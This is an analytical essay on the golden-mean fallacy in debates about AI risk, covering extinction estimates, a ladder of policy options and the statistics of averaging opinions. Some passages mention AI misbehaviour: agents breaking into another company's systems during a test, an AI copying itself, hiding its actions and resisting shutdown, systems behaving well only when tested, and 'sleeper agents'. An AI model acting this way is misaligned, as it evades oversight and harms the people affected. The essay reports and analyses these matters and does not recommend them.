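# The golden-mean fallacy and self-centred calibration in debates about AI safety

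## What it means to be in the middle of the AI safety debate

The golden-mean fallacy, or argument to moderation, is the inference that a position is true or best because it lies between two others. There are many chances to commit it in the debate about AI risk, because so many participants describe themselves as standing between two camps. One example is *An AI Realist Manifesto*, posted in 2023 on LessWrong, a web forum that hosted much of the early argument about AI risk. The manifesto divides the debate into "Doomers", led by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who want restraint because they fear for human survival, and "Foomers", who are building AI and include the AI scientist Yann LeCun and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman. It then claims "a reasonable center" between the two and lists ten beliefs that define it.

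Several of the ten are forecasts. The writer considered AI dangerous, especially if its abilities jump suddenly, but thought sudden jumps unlikely. The writer also expected smaller failures to come before any disaster, people to learn from them, and existing safety methods to carry over to much stronger systems. The writer thought it reasonable to ask the laboratories to slow down voluntarily, but not to involve the government, which the writer believed lacked the capacity to help.

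A commenter disagreed with the writer's account of the field. The commenter thought most people working full-time on the safety of advanced AI already stood between the camps, and that the press hid this by quoting the extremes. The commenter named Paul Christiano, Alex Turner and Steve Byrnes as researchers who fitted neither camp, and vaguely remembered surveys in which the field's estimates of the probability of disaster were far below the 90% or more common at Yudkowsky's institute. The writer partly conceded, maintaining that the leading public figures talked past each other but adding that if most of the field shared the ten beliefs, that was great news and "reasonable centrism" needed more promotion.

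Neither the writer nor the commenter doubted that the centre was a good place to be. They disagreed about who was already there, and the commenter had an impression of the field but no figures. Most of the writer's ten beliefs come with their own reasons, which can be judged regardless of what the overall position is called. The post comes closest to the golden-mean fallacy in a remark about defectors. OpenAI and Anthropic began as safety organisations and drifted towards building, and the writer took this movement between the camps as a sign that neither camp had a firm grasp of the question. The writer may be right, but people change sides for both good and bad reasons, and their doing so is not evidence that the truth lies halfway.

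### What the debate is about

The central worry is superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human beings at every kind of thinking. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) divides the feared routes to catastrophe into two kinds. People could use very powerful AI as a weapon, for instance to design a disease, or they could lose control of it. A system with goals its makers did not intend could copy itself, hide what it was doing and resist being switched off. AI that helps build its own successors makes loss of control more worrying, because each generation might arrive before anyone understood the last.

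Almost nobody thinks that today's systems could do this on their own. People disagree about how soon later ones might, how hard it is to make them safe, and who should have the power to slow the work. Recent events have intensified the debate. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading developers, gave two reasons for wanting AI development to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). One was that incident, and the other was how quickly AI had begun to improve AI.

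In September 2026 the AI safety debate reached people who had never followed it. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post accusing the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. The post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, publicly backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%.

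Hubinger's figure is an extinction estimate, meaning a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. Insiders call it p(doom). The estimates Axios collected range from 99.99%, given by the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, to LeCun's remark that such an outcome is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Elon Musk has said around 20%, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton 10% to 20%, and Amodei 10% to 25%.

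These numbers are less comparable than they look. Hubinger was talking about everyone dying within ten years, while Amodei's 25% was the chance of things going "really, really badly", which includes many other outcomes. There is also no record of past cases from which to calculate the odds. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) describes the figures as experts' best guesses in the absence of much empirical evidence. Hinton has called them wild guesses, presumably including his own.

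An extinction estimate also doesn't determine which policy a person supports, so the two need separate scales. Axios observed that almost nobody would board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of disaster, and some people argue for a ban on that basis. Amodei's estimate is at least as high, yet Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

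### A ladder of policies

For policy, a scale of five steps will do for most purposes:

1. Speed up AI development, with fewer rules.
2. Leave safety to the companies.
3. Require testing by law, and let governments block dangerous training.
4. Pause until developers can show that stronger systems are safe.
5. Prohibit superintelligence.

All five steps have supporters. When the big laboratories supported slowing down in September 2026, Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, pointed to other forces still pushing for acceleration. The manifesto's writer belongs on step 2. Under Amodei's proposals of November 2026, which fit step 3, the law would require risk assessments, testing and audits, put outside evaluators inside the companies, and set speed limits on AI that improves itself. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence, which is step 5.

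Step 4 is close to the view of the physicist Max Tegmark. His *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025) divides the people who worry about AI into those who want their own company or country to reach superintelligence first, and safely, and those who want nobody to race to it. Tegmark wrote that people in the second camp tend to favour binding standards like those for medicines, with no superintelligence until a design meets them.

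Amodei and the manifesto's writer both claim the middle, but they mean different positions by it. Amodei says Anthropic has "sought a middle way" between not building AI and building it recklessly fast. One of the two positions includes new laws, while the other excludes government altogether. Tegmark divided the debate into two camps and placed Amodei in the racing one.

The ladder is one possible ordering of the policies, and not everyone fits on it. It combines two questions, how much to slow down and who should enforce it. The manifesto's writer is cautious on one and permissive on the other. Some people's policies also depend on what others do. One commenter on Tegmark's post wanted a serious attempt at global coordination but did not think a relatively responsible developer should stop alone, which is roughly step 4 if rivals agree and something lower if they don't. Commenters also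 disagreed about how much steps 4 and 5 differ. "Never build it" and "not until it is safe" are different aims, but several people thought the two groups would recommend the same actions for years to come, since a ban can be lifted and a pause can last a long time.

A deeper objection is that the disagreement may not lie along a line at all. Yglesias (2024), in *What the AI debate is really about*, argued that few of the people who raise safety concerns think humanity is doomed, and that most of their supposed opposites doubt superintelligence is coming rather than being optimistic about AI. Such a doubter may want tough rules on biased algorithms and regard talk of extinction as hype, and no step on the ladder captures both opinions. *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public* similarly argues that there are three sides, any two of which may ally against the third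 depending on the question. In one public debate on extinction risk, a booster of AI and a self-described realist were on the same team against the "doomers". With three sides, there is no obvious middle. The ladder is still useful for examples, because people who claim the centre nearly always have some such line in mind.

### Four things "the centre" can mean

Suppose someone does have a line in mind. "I'm in the centre" could then be any of four claims.

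Being in the middle could mean being at the midpoint, halfway between two bounds, which are the positions a person treats as the ends of the debate. With bounds at steps 1 and 5, the midpoint is step 3. The midpoint can be a view that nobody holds. If LeCun's extinction estimate above is counted as zero, the midpoint between his and Yampolskiy's is about 50%, far from the figures given by Musk, Hinton and Amodei.

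It could be about the median, the position with half of some population on either side. Among those same five people, ranked by their estimates using the middle of each range, the median is Amodei's 17.5%. If Yampolskiy's estimate dropped from 99.99% to 60%, the median would not change, but the midpoint would fall to 30%.

A median is always the median of a particular group. Tegmark's post also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people interested in doing good by careful reasoning, as *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*. A commenter there reported a poll of 39 of the forum's users. From the strictest view to the loosest, 13% wanted human-level AI never built, 26% wanted a pause now, 21% wanted a pause if some specified event or threshold arrived, and 31% wanted other regulation. The remaining tenth were neutral or wanted to go faster. The median respondent,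 the twentieth of the 39, was therefore among those who wanted a conditional pause. But the respondents were people who chose to vote on one website, and another commenter objected that the movement's main funders and institutions were missing from the poll.

A person may instead mean a moderate strategy, one that asks for small or cheap changes. Whether a strategy is moderate in this sense depends on the rules already in force, not on anyone's opinions. "The centre" can also be a compliment, as in "the sensible centre", where it means the reasonable position, the one that the evidence and arguments support best, wherever it falls in the range of opinion.

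One imaginary person is enough to show that the four differ. Maria lives in a country that leaves AI safety to the companies, and she supports step 3. She thinks of herself as a centrist because she has heard from people who want every rule gone and from people who want superintelligence banned, and judged by the midpoint, she is right.

Now suppose, using invented numbers, that of every 100 adults in her country, 5 favour step 1, 10 favour step 2, 25 favour step 3, 35 favour step 4 and 25 favour step 5. The first three steps account for 40 people and the first four for 75, so the median is step 4. Sixty of the 100 want something stricter than Maria does, so she is on the permissive side in her own country.

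Her strategy isn't especially moderate either. Her government has no power to stop a company from training a model, and she wants to give it that power, probably against well-funded opposition. A moderate strategy in that country would stay close to step 2, perhaps also requiring companies to publish their safety tests.

Whether step 3 is the reasonable position depends on facts about AI. If tests can reliably catch a dangerous system before it does harm, the case for step 3 is strong. If systems can tell when they are being tested and behave well because of it, passing is much weaker evidence of safety, and the case for steps 4 and 5 is stronger. If superintelligence is many decades away, step 2 might be enough for now. Suppose the evidence favours step 5. Then the midpoint is at 3, the median at 4, the moderate strategy near 2 and the reasonable position at 5, so Maria can truthfully call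 herself a centrist in only one of these four senses.

One person can also combine an extreme belief with a moderate strategy, or a moderate belief with an extreme strategy. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 90% may spend a career asking companies for slightly better tests, because the companies will agree to them. Safety writers disagree about whether such work with the companies eventually distorts the researcher's judgement. Someone with a middling estimate can just as consistently demand a ban, because they think a 15% chance of extinction is far too high.

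### Three claims to test

The manifesto's phrase "a reasonable center" conflates two of these meanings, as if a position were reasonable because it lies between the camps. The objection is that being in the middle does not by itself support a position. This objection needs care, because people do sometimes learn something by averaging opinions, and a juror who hears two exaggerated stories may be wise to believe neither.

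Another claim is that the middle depends on which extremes a person picks. Amodei placed it between not building AI at all and building it recklessly, while the manifesto placed it between Yudkowsky and the builders, and they arrived at different policies. If the choice of extremes can change the policy, then a person who defends a view as the midpoint should also justify that choice.

The last claim is that people may judge how moderate or extreme a view is by its distance from their own views and those of their social circle. That circle consists of the colleagues, friends and online acquaintances they hear from regularly, who are not a fair sample of humanity. "Self-centred calibration" is a fair description of this habit. An engineer at an AI company and an organiser of protests against it could both fall into it, and each would sincerely report that most sensible people hold views close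 to their own. The proposed remedy is a representative poll, a survey whose sample is drawn or weighted to match a stated population such as US adults. A good poll could show them both where that population's median lies, but it would take further argument to show that the median is right.

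## When the middle is evidence of the truth and when it is not

The argument from the middle is valid when someone writes it out in full:

1. Two sides disagree about something that lies along a line, such as a probability or a degree of regulation.
2. Each side is partly wrong.
3. The sides err in opposite directions, so the truth lies between them.
4. The errors are about equal in size.
5. Therefore the truth is close to the midpoint.

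Anyone who accepts the first four statements must accept the fifth. The golden-mean fallacy is to draw that conclusion from the disagreement alone, or from the disagreement plus a feeling that both sides have overstated their case.

The midpoint between two estimates is exactly right only when their errors are equal and opposite. If the truth is T, and one side is too low by a and the other too high by b, the midpoint is T + (b − a)/2, so it misses by half the difference between the errors. If one side is too low by 2 and the other too high by 40, the midpoint is too high by 19, and splitting the difference is far less accurate than adopting the first side's estimate. If both sides are too high, by a and by b, the errors don't cancel and the midpoint is T + (a + b)/2.

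People who argue from the middle seldom support the claim that the two sides' errors are opposite, and hardly ever the claim that they are equal. Even the claim that each side is partly wrong needs support, because when two people give incompatible answers, at least one is wrong but the other may be exactly right. Palomar College's *False Compromise* describes the usual shortcut, "splitting the difference," in which a person announces that both sides have gone too far without confronting the arguments of either. Someone who knows that both sides have gone too far must already have some idea where the truth is, and could give the reasons for that instead.

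None of this counts against middle positions that are supported by reasons. Maria, the imaginary supporter of step 3 on the policy ladder, commits the fallacy if her whole case is that some people want no rules and others want a ban, but not if she argues that tests can catch dangerous systems in time.

### Aristotle, compromise and other near relations

The fallacy shares its name with the golden mean, an ideal that people usually trace to Aristotle, but he rejected the inference. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he describes each moral virtue as lying between two vices, as courage lies between cowardice and rashness, but warns against reading this as arithmetic. Six is halfway between two and ten for everybody. But if ten pounds of food is too much for a particular person and two pounds too little, the trainer won't necessarily order six, which may be too little for the wrestler Milo and too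 much for a beginner.

The right amount depends on the person and the occasion, and finding it takes practical wisdom. A person can tell what would have been too much or too little only after finding it, so the mean is the result of a judgement and cannot replace one. Aristotle adds that virtue, though a mean by definition, is "with regard to what is best and right an extreme". Some acts, such as theft and murder, have no mean because no amount of them is right. He also noticed that where the intermediate state has no name, as with ambition, the people at the extremes claim to be in the middle.

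Compromise is different again, because it settles a conflict between interests. If two heirs both want a field, dividing it may be fair even if neither already owned half. A legislature split between steps 2 and 4 might likewise pass step 3 because both factions can live with it, and that is a good reason to pass a law. But compromise can be dangerous when the dispute is about a fact. Suppose one engineer thinks a bridge can carry 10 tonnes and another thinks 40. Posting a limit of 25 tonnes would end the argument, but if the cautious engineer is right, a truck within that limit could collapse the bridge. AI policy involves both conflicts between interests and factual questions about safety, and people who recommend compromise don't always notice which they are discussing.

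Journalists create false balance when they give a fringe claim the same standing as a well-supported one, as when a story about smoking gives a tobacco company's denial the same weight as the medical research. The journalist need not draw any conclusion, but a reader who settles on the middle position, that cigarettes are probably somewhat harmful, commits the golden-mean fallacy.

Yudkowsky has criticised another mistake, which he calls the "fallacy of gray". People who make it notice that nothing is certain and nobody is perfect, and conclude that all views are equally uncertain and all people equally flawed. We can't be certain that the Sun is mostly hydrogen and helium, or that the Moon isn't cheese, but these claims are not equally doubtful. Someone who commits the fallacy of gray has given up ranking positions at all, unlike someone who commits the golden-mean fallacy and thinks one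 position is better than the rest because of where it stands. In the AI debate, people commit the fallacy of gray when they say that 1% and 50% are equally good guesses because nobody knows the chance of extinction. They can't both be good guesses, and evidence can favour one of them without proving it.

### When averaging works

The best case for trusting the middle comes from statistics. In *Vox Populi*, Galton (1907) examined a competition at a cattle show in Plymouth, where people paid sixpence to guess how much meat an ox would yield. After discarding 13 defective or illegible cards, he had 787 guesses. Their median was 1,207 pounds, within 1% of the published weight of 1,198. The individual guesses varied much more, with a tenth below about 1,109 pounds and a tenth above 1,267.

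The result was even better than Galton reported. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to Galton's working papers and found copying errors. The ox had weighed 1,197 pounds, which was also the mean of the guesses, and the median guess was 1,208. According to the ranked list that Wallis describes, 352 people guessed too low, 434 guessed too high and one got it right. So the errors lay on both sides of the true weight and cancelled in the mean.

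The competition is weak support for splitting the difference, partly because Galton used every card. The midpoint between the lowest and highest guesses would have depended on only two people. One guess of 10,000 pounds would have moved that midpoint by thousands of pounds, the mean by about 11 pounds and the median hardly at all.

Conditions were also unusually good. Galton observed that no passion or oratory had swayed the competitors, that the fee discouraged practical jokes, and that the prize gave everyone a motive to be accurate. He also thought the average competitor was about as well equipped to judge an ox as the average voter was to judge a political question. Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, disagreed, suspecting that the great majority of the entrants were butchers, farmers and others who worked with cattle and had to estimate such weights for a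 living. If so, the ox competition shows the result of averaging estimates from people with relevant expertise.

Averaging can help even with only two people, if their estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth, which Larrick and Soll (2006) call bracketing in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*. They point out that the error of the average must then be smaller than the average of the two judges' errors. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, illustrate this with a quantity whose true value is 100. The first two rows below use their numbers, and the last row adds a case in which one judge is wildly wrong.

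| Two estimates | Their average | Error of the average | Expected error of picking one at random | Error of the better estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 and 120 | 115 | 15 | 15 | 10 |
| 110 and 80 | 95 | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| 110 and 60 | 85 | 15 | 25 | 10 |

Suppose the true value is 100. If two judges estimate 110 and 120, both are too high, and averaging their estimates is no better on average than picking one at random. If they estimate 110 and 80, the errors are the same size as before but in opposite directions, so averaging cancels most of the error. If they estimate 110 and 60, the average still beats a random pick, but it is worse than the better judge's estimate alone. Herzog and Hertwig show that, in general, when two estimates bracket the truth, averaging in the second improves on the first only if the second error is less than three times as large. A person with a fairly good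 estimate can therefore make it worse by moving halfway towards a very bad one.

Herzog and Hertwig asked 101 students in Basel to date 40 historical events, such as the discovery of electricity, and compared each student's guesses with those of a randomly chosen other student. The two guesses fell on opposite sides of the correct date only 17.6% of the time. The argument from the middle relies on opposite errors, which were therefore absent in more than four out of five cases. Averaging still reduced the error by about 7% on average, because it helped in some cases and did no worse than picking one of the two guesses at random in the others. The 17.6% figure depends on the questions and the people, so it can't be applied to other subjects, but it shows that two people who disagree may well be wrong in the same direction.

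The review chapter *The Social Psychology of the Wisdom of Crowds* explains that people's estimates are more likely to bracket the truth, with some too high and others too low, when their errors are independent. In Duke Fuqua's *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, Soll says that independence takes people with different perspectives, information and training. If a thousand people have all read the same book, their average estimate may be little more accurate than one person's.

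People tend to undervalue averaging when it would help. In Larrick and Soll's experiments, many participants believed that the average of two estimates would be no more accurate than a typical judge. They made this mistake less often when the estimates visibly fell on both sides of the truth. So a person might trust the middle too much in a political argument but too little when combining two colleagues' cost estimates.

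The best combination of several probability forecasts may lie outside their whole range. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) found that averaged forecasts of international events became more accurate when they were pushed away from 50%, towards 0 or 100%. One reason is that errors near the ends of the scale are lopsided. If the best estimate is 90%, a forecaster can be too high by at most 10 points but too low by as many as 90, so the average gets pulled towards the middle. The other reason is that careful people hedge for what they don't know. If several forecasters each say 60% based on different evidence, someone with all of their evidence could reasonably be much more confident than any of them.

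Baron and colleagues replace an average forecast p with pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ), where a sets how strongly the forecast is pushed towards 0% or 100%. With a at 2.5, a value they use for illustration, 60% becomes about 73% and 15% becomes roughly 1%. Applying the formula to extinction estimates would be a mistake, because choosing a requires checking past forecasts against what happened, and extinction estimates have no such record. The people who give them have also read much of the same evidence. In some cases, Baron and colleagues found that the best correction went the other way, towards 50%, apparently because the original judgements were much too extreme. The technique shows that a sensible combination of views can fall outside their range, though it doesn't settle how large the risk from AI is.

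### Do the two AI camps err in opposite directions?

The debate between those who want to build AI quickly and those who fear it is very different from the guessing at Galton's cattle show. It is full of passion and oratory, and nobody will know who was right until it is too late to reward the best guess. The camps also constantly read and answer each other, and the defections noted in *An AI Realist Manifesto* suggest that they draw on the same ideas. If so, their errors are unlikely to be independent.

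Boosters and doomers agree on some questions. *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public* imagines a debate on whether something like AGI, meaning AI with roughly human abilities across the board, will arrive within five years. Boosters and doomers would both argue yes, against realists who think the claims for AI are vastly overblown. Suppose boosters say three years and doomers say five. If the right answer is thirty, the midpoint of four is about as far off as either estimate. The shared expectation of boosters and doomers looks stronger in late 2026 than it did in 2023, and may be right. But it has to be judged on the evidence about AI progress, because the two camps' views have a common source and their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

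Averaging looks better suited to the question of how dangerous AI is. People who expect disaster are more likely to take up safety work, and people who don't are more likely to build AI, so the two groups probably lean in opposite directions regardless of how dangerous AI actually is. One participant in a LessWrong discussion remarked that AI safety experts are self-selected for pessimism. These opposite leanings are a reason to suspect that the truth lies somewhere between the views of the average safety researcher and the average enthusiast.

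Even if the truth lies between two estimates, that is a weak reason for choosing the midpoint, because nothing suggests that the two errors are equal. Near the ends of the probability scale, there is much more room to err in one direction than in the other. If the real chance of extinction is 1%, a pessimist can be too high by 99 points, but an optimist can be too low by only one. The midpoint of 0% and 90% is 45%, which is 44 points too high if the real chance is 1% and 35 points too low if it is 80%. A range that wide excludes so little that, even when it contains the right figure, it gives a government almost no help in deciding what to do.

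### Whether there is a middle path

Some writers doubt that a middle course is available in policy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had warned about superintelligence for years, told an interviewer in 2023 that society should worry a little more about AI. But he said it might come to worry too much and never build advanced AI, which he thought would be tragic. When the interviewer suggested a "Goldilocks level" of feeling, Bostrom replied that public concern was more like a wrecking ball, which nobody could control precisely.

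Mowshowitz (2023) took the worry further in *Bostrom Goes Unheard* and raised the possibility that "there is, in practice, no middle path". Humanity might have only three choices: to build AGI almost as fast as possible and hope that making it safe proves easy, to build it in the belief that AI should replace people, or never to build it. Of these, Mowshowitz would choose never to build it. Mowshowitz also hoped for targeted rules that would stop dangerous systems until people knew how to make them safe, and leave ordinary uses alone.

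The argument is about whether restraint can last. A middle path requires governments to block dangerous training runs for as long as necessary, across rival countries, even as training gets easier and the temptation to break the limits grows. Governments must also restrict the right systems. Mowshowitz feared rules that would burden everyday AI and leave the most powerful systems alone. A half-measure may then give way to a race, become a ban, or stay in place and do very little to reduce the danger.

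One reply is that most policies come in degrees. A law can set the size of training run that needs a licence, the number of tests a system must pass, or the length of a pause. In 2023 Mowshowitz could ask what a middle path would even look like, and by November 2026 Amodei had described one. "Never" also seems too absolute for the cautious end of the list, which could instead be "not until it is safe". Middle policies therefore exist on paper, but the reply is less convincing about results, because gradual changes in a policy can have abrupt effects. If a system beyond some level of capability would escape control for good, slowing down gives people more time to prepare, but whether that time is enough depends on how hard the problem is.

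*Bostrom Goes Unheard* quotes a different objection from Rob Miles, who also writes and speaks about AI risk. Miles expected society to overreact and underreact at once, taking dramatic steps that achieve little while neglecting simple ones that would help a lot. Reactions therefore don't fall on a single scale, which undermines both the search for a Goldilocks level and the claim that only the extremes work. For example, a country could ban school chatbots and leave frontier laboratories alone, and "moderate" would be a useless description of its response.

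Even if precaution could be set on a single dial, the best setting would depend on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose nobody knows how much precaution AI will need, and each unit too little does nine times as much harm as each unit too much. Then a government should keep adding precaution past its median guess, until there is only a one-in-ten chance that more is needed. At that point, another unit has a one-in-ten chance of preventing nine units of harm and a nine-in-ten chance of causing one, so the expected benefit and harm are equal. A moderate estimate of how much precaution is needed can therefore support a policy that looks extreme.

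The writers who responded to Bostrom disagreed about that ratio. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post argued that humanity would have a thousand years to correct an overshoot, whereas an undershoot would kill everybody. Bostrom feared that a stigma against AI could become permanent, and that some other disaster, such as an engineered disease, might arrive before anyone had superintelligence to help prevent it. Rob Bensinger of MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, thought that both rushing ahead and never building superintelligence would be catastrophic, but that underreaction was much more likely and much more harmful. Mowshowitz would accept a risk of extinction above 2%, but far below 50%, rather than never build AGI. These disagreements are about probabilities, harms and human institutions, and evidence could shift any of them, but finding out which position is in the middle would not.

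### Balanced reasoning and strong conclusions

Even people who reject the midpoint as a guide may expect a fair-minded person to end up near it. In an exchange on LessWrong, one participant believed that AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, was easy, and called this view optimism. A critic answered that optimism is not a neutral, balanced view, and that a balanced writer would have included many more caveats. The reply was that by this standard an argument about the facts could only end in the middle, and that a balanced look at the possibilities may end in a strong conclusion "without a forest of caveats".

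The reply is right about the logic. A judge who has listened carefully to both sides may convict without making the trial unfair. Balance is a matter of how a person handles evidence, so the position they end with is a poor test of it. A better test is whether they looked for the best opposing arguments and would have accepted evidence of the same quality against their own view.

Still, the critic had a point in saying, from experience, that people who want to found a company talk themselves into believing it will succeed, giving the good signs too much weight. A hopeful or gloomy temperament can similarly distort forecasts about AI. Another participant noted that LessWrong's writers call themselves pessimists all the time and nobody demands extra caveats. Confidence is a fair reason to ask someone for evidence, provided that one also asks confident pessimists.

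The opposite error is to think a view more likely to be true because it is extreme. It tends to attract people who have learned to distrust the middle. Yudkowsky comes close to it in a comment on *epistemic advantages of working as a moderate*, where he argues that "moderates" are selected for believing nice-sounding things regardless of whether they are true. If he is right, agreement among moderates is weaker evidence than it appears. But discounting their agreement doesn't prove them wrong, and the question still has to be judged on the remaining evidence.

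Mowshowitz runs a similar risk in saying that people who never invite accusations of overreaction can be sure they are underreacting. This is reasonable when underreaction does much more harm than overreaction, since the right policy will then often look excessive afterwards. But people who are overreacting get the same accusations, so a person can't tell from the accusations whether they are overreacting. Being an outcast is no better as evidence of being right, because people remember the lone dissenters who were right and rarely keep track of the others.

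The extremity of an estimate cannot be evidence that it is correct. Yampolskiy's 99.99% and LeCun's near-zero are both extreme estimates of the same risk. If extremity made an estimate more credible, it would make both of these more credible, but they cannot both be right.

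## How the choice of extremes moves the centre

*Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (March 2023), by the blogger Scott Alexander, lists eight estimates of the risk of extinction from AI. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave 2% and the philosopher Will MacAskill 3%. The median machine-learning researcher in a survey by Katja Grace said 5–10%, Paul Christiano said 10–20%, and the average person working on AI alignment said about 30%. The forecaster Eli Lifland gave 35%, the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky gave 50% on a somewhat different question, and Yudkowsky seemed to put the risk above 90%. Some of these people have probably changed their minds since, but the list still works as an arithmetic example.

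The first row below takes the middle of each range and counts Yudkowsky as 90%. The other rows make small changes to the list.

| Who is on the list | Midpoint of the highest and lowest | Median |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 46% | 22.5% |
| Without Yudkowsky | 26% | 15% |
| Without Aaronson | 46.5% | 30% |
| All eight, plus two more people at 90% | 46% | 32.5% |

Leaving out Yudkowsky lowers the midpoint by 20 points, even though the other seven estimates stay the same. Leaving out Aaronson hardly changes it, because the next-lowest estimate, MacAskill's, is 3%. A single extreme estimate affects the median less, but the median still depends on who is on the list. Adding two people at 90% would raise the median by 10 points without moving the midpoint.

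Alexander warned readers that the list wrongly made it look as if everyone except Yudkowsky was at 50% or below. He had trouble thinking of other doomers whom readers would have heard of and who had publicly given a specific number. The list therefore has a selection bias towards famous people willing to name a number. Two of the entries also summarise whole groups of researchers, yet each counts once, the same as Aaronson.

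Alexander's own estimate was about 33%. That is lower than the midpoint of the full list but higher than its median, and without Yudkowsky it is higher than both. Alexander could therefore be called an optimist or a pessimist, depending on whether the list includes Yudkowsky and which average is used. Alexander's argument for 33% did not rely on these comparisons. Alexander expected that somewhat cooperative AIs, smart enough to help prevent a disaster, would arrive before any AI that could kill everyone. The main doubt was whether those cooperative AIs might be "sleeper agents" that behave well until they have a chance to strike. Judging whether 33% is too high requires examining that argument.

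### The middle also depends on the scale

Even two people who agree on the bounds can disagree about what is halfway between them. Suppose the bounds are estimates of 0.1% and 90% for the chance of extinction. The ordinary average is about 45%, but that is 450 times the lower estimate and half the higher one, so it is far from halfway for anyone who compares the estimates by ratio.

The geometric mean, which is the square root of the two numbers multiplied together, is 3%. That is 30 times 0.1% and a thirtieth of 90%, so it is the same ratio away from both estimates. A third method takes the geometric mean of the odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds of extinction are 1 to 999 for the first person and 9 to 1 for the second. Their geometric mean is about 1 to 10.5, or a probability of 8.7%.

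| Method | Middle of 0.1% and 90% | Middle of 2% and 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 45% | 46% |
| Average of log-odds | 8.7% | 30% |
| Geometric mean | 3% | 13% |

The second column uses the bounds of Alexander's list. Raising the lowest estimate from 0.1% to 2% barely changes a midpoint calculated on the percentage scale, but more than triples one calculated on the log-odds scale. If the lowest estimate is exactly zero, the geometric mean is zero whatever the other estimate is, and the log-odds midpoint is undefined because zero has no logarithm.

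Percentages suit a calculation of expected deaths, since each extra percentage point adds the same number of deaths wherever one starts. Log-odds suit reasoning from evidence, because a given piece of evidence multiplies the odds by the same factor whatever they were before. The geometric mean has a flaw: its result depends on whether people are asked about extinction or survival. If the same two people state their chances of survival, 99.9% and 10%, the geometric mean is about 32%. That implies a 68% chance of extinction, instead of the 3% found by averaging their chances of extinction the same way. A person who says "somewhere in the middle" has usually not thought about any of this, and is probably using percentages because people state their estimates that way.

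The policy ladder has a similar problem, because its midpoint depends on how many steps someone chose to draw, even when nobody's opinion changes. The midpoint is now step 3, mandatory testing with a government power to block training. Some of Tegmark's commenters thought that a pause and a prohibition would amount to the same thing for years. If so, steps 4 and 5 could be merged, and the midpoint would fall between leaving safety to the companies and testing by law. But the poll on the Effective Altruism Forum separated pausing now from pausing if some threshold is reached. Adding that extra step to the original ladder would put the midpoint between testing and a conditional pause.

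### One line, two camps or three sides

The ladder and the probability scale both put people on a line. The three-sided account of the debate, which divides people into boosters, doomers and realists, shows what can go wrong when one line isn't enough. According to *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public*, boosters and doomers think AGI may be only a few years away. Doomers and realists think AI carries serious risks that boosters play down. Realists and boosters think extinction should not be a big worry now.

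Suppose the three groups are equally large, and someone looking for the centre takes the majority view on each question. They would conclude that AGI may be close, that AI carries serious risks, and that extinction isn't a big worry. No group holds all three views, because the boosters reject the second, the doomers the third and the realists the first.

The post also includes a guess at how the groups would judge the European Union's AI Act. Realists would call it a start, boosters would say it stifles innovation, and doomers would dislike it because it misses the main danger. Boosters and doomers would therefore both vote no, but a compromise that weakened the law would satisfy the boosters and annoy the doomers.

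Commenters on the post thought three sides were still too few. One wanted separate scales for how dangerous AI is, how much to worry about the power it gives companies and governments, and how hard it is to make safe. This commenter thought Altman and Yudkowsky roughly agree about the danger but disagree about how hard it is to make AI safe. The commenter also noticed that the three groups left out the heads of the big laboratories, who think AI is very risky and that building it carefully could "save us all". Their place depends on the scale, since they are near the doomers in how much they worry and near the boosters in what they want to do next.

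Tegmark's two camps have the opposite defect, because there is no middle between them. Tegmark observed that the leaders of several laboratories, including Amodei, had signed a 2023 statement about the risk of extinction. In 2025 he offered the chief executives of all the US frontier companies a new statement, against building superintelligence, and none signed. Amodei is therefore on the worried side of the first statement and the permissive side of the second, even if his opinions did not change in between. Signatures are also a crude measure, because a person who agrees with nine-tenths of a statement and a person who rejects all of it may both end up not signing.

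*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes another popular division, the stereotype that one camp cares about present harms such as bias and another about future catastrophe. It traces some of the tension to an open letter of March 2023, in which over 30,000 people asked AI laboratories to pause the largest training runs for at least six months. Some of the letter's sharpest critics were researchers who wanted companies held responsible for harm they were already doing. Anyone who placed those critics at the permissive end because they opposed the pause would have badly misread their views.

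Bristow and colleagues find that the supposed camps overlap a good deal. Both want strong regulation, distrust the AI companies, and support many of the same proposals. They disagree about whether AI could escape human control. But people also differ over open-source models, concentrated power, how much anyone can steer technology, and whether AI will soon do most paid work, and their answers come in many combinations. Bristow and colleagues worry that repeating the two-camp picture could make it true, because people would start to choose their opinions to match their camp.

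A line is still useful when a decision involves a single scale. Legislators voting on how long a mandatory safety test should last, for example, can be ordered by the length they prefer, and the median legislator's position is clear. Problems arise when people treat a line that fits one decision as a map of everyone's opinions about AI.

### Experiments on ranges and context

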